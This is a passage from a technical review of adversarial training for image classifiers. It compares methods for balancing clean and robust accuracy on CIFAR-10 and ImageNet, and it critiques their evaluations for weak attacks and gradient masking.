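The rule behaves strangely around q = 0.8. As q rises towards 0.8, s falls to zero and the update becomes purely adversarial, but just above 0.8 it becomes purely clean. The rule also doesn't solve the problem that Xue and colleagues use to motivate it. When v = −u, an equal mixture of the gradients is zero and training gets stuck, but their formula gives s = 1, so its update is zero too. The target c builds in a preference for clean accuracy. With c = 0.8, the update never raises the clean loss to first order, but it raises the adversarial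 loss whenever q is below −0.6.

### Does the robustness survive a stronger attack?

Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With c = 0.8, the network reached 86.59% clean accuracy, compared with 82.39% for a fixed weight of 0.5. The table gives accuracy under PGD and under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Test budget | PGD, fixed weight | PGD, conflict-aware | AutoPGD, fixed weight | AutoPGD, conflict-aware |
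|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.03% | 74.42% | 39.96% | 63.01% |
| 16/255 | 42.48% | 73.11% | 24.86% | 55.55% |
| 24/255 | 40.50% | 71.89% | 19.63% | 48.86% |
| 32/255 | 38.77% | 70.33% | 15.89% | 44.55% |

The growing-budget check casts doubt on Xue and colleagues' claim that the results at large budgets show their method resists stronger attacks. Quadrupling the budget lowers the conflict-aware network's accuracy under PGD by only four points, although accuracy has to fall towards chance as the budget grows. Even the networks that Qin and colleagues trained at 16/255 reached only about 6% at that budget, so an accuracy of 73% is not credible for a network trained at 8/255.

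The fixed-weight network's accuracy under PGD also levels off, so the attack itself is probably weak. During training, PGD took ten steps of 2/255. If the test attack used the same settings and started at the original image, it could change a pixel value by at most 20/255, and budgets above that would have had no effect.

The appendix to the earlier version has stronger tests. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the conflict-aware network's accuracy is 35.17%, less than half its accuracy under PGD. With c = 0.9, clean accuracy rises to 90.09% and AutoAttack accuracy falls to 24.72%, so c behaves much like an ordinary trade-off weight. There is no AutoAttack figure for the fixed-weight network, but both networks were tested against a targeted version of AutoPGD with an ℓ2 budget. At budgets of 0.5 and 2, the conflict-aware network scores 53.56% and 9.04%, and the fixed-weight network scores 53.27%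 and 8.80%. The conflict-aware network's large advantage in robustness disappears in this test, although its advantage in clean accuracy remains.

Xue and colleagues try to rule out gradient masking by showing that their networks do better than networks with fixed loss weights under AutoAttack's random search. In the same test, however, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with no defense scores 70.30%, above both adversarially trained networks with fixed loss weights (68.08% and 66.84%), so the attack is too weak to rule out masking.

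### Held-out data

A second approach chooses the λ that gives the best model on data kept out of training. This is a bilevel problem, because training θ is an optimisation inside the search for λ. Solving it exactly would mean training a complete network for every λ, so the usual shortcut looks only one update ahead. With learning rate η, a training step gives

θ′ = θ − η[(1 − λ)u + λv]

Let V be the loss on held-out data. Since θ′ changes by −η(v − u) for each unit of λ, the chain rule gives the one-step hypergradient:

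dV/dλ = −η ∇V(θ′)ᵀ(v − u)

Descending on V therefore raises λ when the held-out gradient ∇V has a larger product with v than with u, so the weight moves towards whichever training loss currently helps more on held-out data.

The method works only if V already contains a balance. If V is held-out clean loss alone, the method optimises clean accuracy. To include robustness, V has to be a mixture such as (1 − ρ) × held-out clean loss + ρ × held-out adversarial loss, and the user has to choose ρ. If the training and held-out losses are the same functions of θ, training can settle only where both mixtures have zero gradient. Unless u and v are both zero, this requires λ = ρ, so the method learns the value that the user supplied.

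The one-step formula is also short-sighted. With ρ = ½ and matching training and held-out gradients, ∇V is about ½(u + v) for a small step, and its inner product with v − u is ½(‖v‖² − ‖u‖²). The weight on adversarial loss therefore rises exactly when the adversarial gradient is longer than the clean one. Multiple-gradient descent tends to do the reverse. In the example with u = (4, 0) and v = (−1, 1), it chose λ ≈ 0.77, whereas the hypergradient would lower λ.

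Held-out data can add information when the network overfits. The PGD-trained network of Yang, Rashtchian and others did far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, so the λ that works best on new images may differ a lot from ρ. But a single λ for the whole dataset is a crude way to reduce overfitting, and each update of λ needs an attack on held-out images. Updating λ on every batch would roughly double the computation needed for training, while updating it on every tenth batch would add about 10%.

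### Two networks averaged into one

A third approach trains separate networks for the two goals and combines them. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on attacked images. After each batch, a third set of parameters moves slightly towards a mixture of the two:

θ_mix ← 0.999 θ_mix + 0.001 [ m θ_adv + (1 − m) θ_clean ]

From epoch 75 of 120, the method periodically resets both copies to θ_mix, which is also the final network. The mixing ratio m follows a schedule set by hand. In a version with a third copy trained on ℓ2 attacks, the best schedule kept the ℓ∞ copy's ratio at 1 for most of training and then lowered it to 0.

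If both copies start from the same parameters and take one step with the same learning rate, their mixture is θ − η[(1 − m)u + mv], which is a fixed-weight update with λ = m. The method differs from a fixed weight only because the copies take many steps between resets, with each copy using gradients at its own parameters. Consistent with this, in experiments on the three-copy version, resetting every epoch lowered clean accuracy and resetting every five epochs worked best.

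The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, clean | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Half clean, half adversarial | 87.34% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 87.88% | 40.32% | 87.20% | 49.81% |
| Generalist++ | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

Generalist++ beats every fixed weight in the table on both measures. Its ResNet-18 accuracy is only four points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, so there is little sign of masking. The half-and-half ResNet-18 also does better on both measures than the conflict-aware one, although the training recipes differ. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the gains over PGD training are smaller: 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points under AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

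Wang and colleagues did not tune the fixed weights, however. They ran TRADES only at weight 1, and their PGD-trained ResNet-18 is four points less robust than You and Lee's, though more accurate on clean images. The slow averaging of parameters may also explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues note that it can improve both accuracies, and the plain PGD and half-and-half methods don't use it. Their theory doesn't settle the question, since its error bound assumes convex losses. In the one-parameter regression, averaging θ = 1 and θ = 0.73 just gives another point on the same front.

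### Two teachers with adjustable weights

Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, learn the weights on two losses. They use distillation, in which a student network learns to match the predictions of an already trained teacher. Their student has two teachers, an accurate one that supplies the targets for clean images and a robust one that supplies the targets for attacked images.

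The method divides each loss by its value at the start of training. Call the results L_clean and L_adv. The weight on the adversarial loss then moves towards that loss's share of the total:

w_adv ← 0.975 w_adv + 0.025 · L_adv/(L_clean + L_adv)

The clean weight follows the same rule, so the two weights still add up to 1. If the clean loss has fallen to 10% of its initial value and the adversarial loss to 40%, the adversarial weight drifts towards 0.8. The goal is equal relative progress on both losses, measured from their initial values. This goal does not account for how often attacks happen or how much harm they do.

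Apart from the slow averaging, and up to an overall scale, this is the same as minimising a weighted sum of squared losses instead of a weighted sum of losses, with each square divided by that loss's initial value. The derivative of each term is proportional to the loss, so the loss that has fallen less gets the larger weight.

A second rule adjusts each teacher's temperature, the number that divides its class scores before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. After each batch, the rule lowers the temperature of the teacher with the higher entropy by 0.001 and raises the other's by the same amount, keeping both between 1 and 10. Zhao and colleagues see this as equalising the teachers' knowledge, which they define as the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. This definition measures only confidence, so a confidently wrong teacher would count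 as knowledgeable.

The next table compares their ResNet-18 with TRADES and with RSLAD, a method that uses only the robust teacher.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.00% | 49.03% | 57.75% | 23.26% |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 58.25% | 26.50% |
| Two balanced teachers | 88.20% | 47.44% | 65.08% | 23.98% |

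On CIFAR-10, the second teacher raises clean accuracy by 4.2 points over RSLAD and lowers robustness by 3.5 points. The average of the two accuracies rises by only 0.3 points, so the second teacher mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average rises by 2.2 points, and the method beats TRADES on both measures.

In an ablation by Zhao and colleagues, learning the weights accounted for little of the improvement. Compared with a baseline that used two teachers and fixed both weights at one half, learned weights raised the average of clean and robust accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points under two versions of PGD and one other attack. When the temperature rule was already in use, the gain was only 0.15 to 0.33 points. Tuning the fixed weight could easily make up a difference of that size.

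### Different weights for different images

A single λ treats all images alike, although some are far from the decision boundary and others are right next to it. Geometry-aware reweighting, an early attempt to use this difference, counts the PGD steps needed to change the model's answer. If the attack succeeds after κ of at most T steps, the image's adversarial loss gets the weight

½ + ½ tanh(5(1 − 2κ/T))

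With T = 10, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the model already misclassifies, 0.98 if the attack succeeds in three steps, 0.5 if it takes five and 0.02 if it takes seven. The weight is about 0.00005 for images on which the attack fails after all ten steps, so these images have almost no effect on training.

Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, tested this method against their own, anti-robust weighting. They start from the TRADES objective and multiply the divergence for each image by 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class under attack:

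clean loss + 2λ(1 − p) × divergence

An image with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.2λ, and one with p = 0.1 gets 1.8λ. The factor comes from a bound on robust error that counts a changed prediction only when the probability of the correct class under attack is below one half. The final objective is no longer a bound, as the paper acknowledges, because the divergence can be smaller than the error it replaces.

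Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't put more weight on vulnerable images than TRADES does in the main comparison. TRADES uses a weight of 6. Anti-robust weighting uses λ = 3, which gives a weight of 6(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class under attack, so the weight never exceeds 6. The method lowers the penalty on robust images and leaves it almost unchanged on the most vulnerable ones. Unlike TRADES, it also uses the label in the penalty. As the algorithm is written, training also differentiates the factor 1 − p, which directly rewards a higher p.

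The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. The full method includes label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| Geometry-aware weights | 85.44% | 67.27% | 46.41% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| TRADES, label smoothing | 86.33% | 57.45% | 54.66% |
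| Anti-robust weights | 86.83% | 58.34% | 55.01% |
| Anti-robust weights, label smoothing | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

Training with geometry-aware weights gives almost ten points higher accuracy than plain PGD training against PGD attacks, but more than seven points lower accuracy against AutoAttack. On SVHN, its accuracy falls from 70.29% under PGD to 38.26% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking. The weights may contribute to the masking because they depend on whether PGD succeeds, and once PGD fails on an image, training does little to make that image safer.

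The gains from anti-robust weighting are small but persist under AutoAttack. When both methods use label smoothing, anti-robust weighting beats TRADES by 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of robust accuracy, with standard errors of at most about 0.14 points. Yang and colleagues also varied λ for both methods, and anti-robust weighting had the better trade-off throughout, under both PGD and AutoAttack.

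The improvement is largest on the least robust images, as it should be. When test images are grouped by how well a PGD-trained network resisted attacks on them, the number in the least robust group that were still classified correctly under ten-step PGD rose from 317 with TRADES to 357. In the most robust group, it rose only from 3,524 to 3,529. Clean accuracy on the worst class rose from 67.10% to 74.51%.

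### Weights from a teacher's uncertainty

Distillation offers another signal for weighting images. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, noticed that very robust teachers often produce less robust students. They attribute this to attacks that fool the student but hardly affect the teacher. The teacher stays extremely confident on such images, and the student overfits when trained on those predictions.

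One distillation method multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked image. With ten classes, and the remaining probability spread evenly, the weight is 0.54 when the teacher gives one class 90% and 0.01 when it gives one class 99.9%. A second version adds a clean distillation loss, whose weight is found by dividing the entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. Images on which the attack barely affects the teacher count mainly towards clean accuracy, so the balance between the two losses differs from image to image. A fixed coefficient still sets the overall strength of the clean term.

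The table gives ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. The very robust teacher has an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%. "Equal weights" refers to IGDM, the distillation method that Lee and Chung build on.

| Teacher | Weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very robust | Equal | 84.75% | 44.94% |
| Very robust | Entropy | 84.27% | 50.34% |
| Very robust | Entropy, with clean term | 85.54% | 50.14% |
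| Less robust | Equal | 85.31% | 52.55% |
| Less robust | Entropy | 85.78% | 52.69% |

With the very robust teacher, entropy weights improve the version with a clean term by 5.2 points under AutoAttack and 0.8 points in clean accuracy. In a similar test with another robust teacher, they also raised accuracy under a gradient-free attack from 52.01% to 58.61%, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. But the gain almost disappears with the less robust teacher, whose attacks transfer well, and equal weights with that teacher give a more robust student than entropy weights with the very robust one. The entropy weights therefore mainly compensate for a poor choice of teacher, which is useful because, as Lee and Chung point out, nobody knows in advance how well a given teacher will work.

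### Changing the budget instead

The budget can also vary during training. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) constrains the adversarial loss instead of fixing the budget, so the size of the perturbation depends on how robust the network currently is. The paper reports that this reduces overfitting, improves robustness over standard adversarial training, and gives precise control over the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

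A linear two-class model shows how such a constraint could work if it applied to each image separately. Suppose the attack stops when the loss reaches 0.693, the value at the decision boundary. If ‖w‖ = 1, an image with margin 1 gets a budget of 1, and an image with margin 0.3 gets a budget of 0.3. A misclassified image gets no perturbation because its loss is already above the limit. The budgets grow as training increases the margins.

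This fits the experiment in *Robust Alignment*, where weaker perturbations on images near the boundary improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. But the limit on the loss now sets the balance, as λ did, and someone still has to choose it. A higher limit allows stronger attacks and favours robustness.

### Moving the front or moving along it?

Learning a single weight for the whole dataset offers little beyond what a fixed weight can do. When training converges, (1 − λ)u + λv is zero for the final λ, so the network is also a stationary point of training with that λ fixed from the start. Learning the weight can change which stationary point training reaches. It might also keep training in a non-convex part of the front, where descent with a fixed weight would move away. Apart from these effects, it picks a point that a sweep over fixed weights could have found, and the conflict-aware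 results under strong attacks give no good reason to doubt this.

Weights that differ between images can move the trade-off front between clean and robust accuracy, because they change the objective. The best evidence is for anti-robust weighting, since Yang and colleagues compared whole sweeps of the weight under AutoAttack, but the shift is only about one point on each measure. Generalist++ reports a larger shift, but confirming it would require a sweep of fixed weights trained with the same parameter averaging.

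More data has improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy more than any of these weighting rules, as in the self-training experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues added half a million images, anti-robust weighting reached 91.57% clean accuracy and 60.91% under AutoAttack. HAT, a variant of TRADES with one fixed weight for all images, reached 91.50% and 60.96%.
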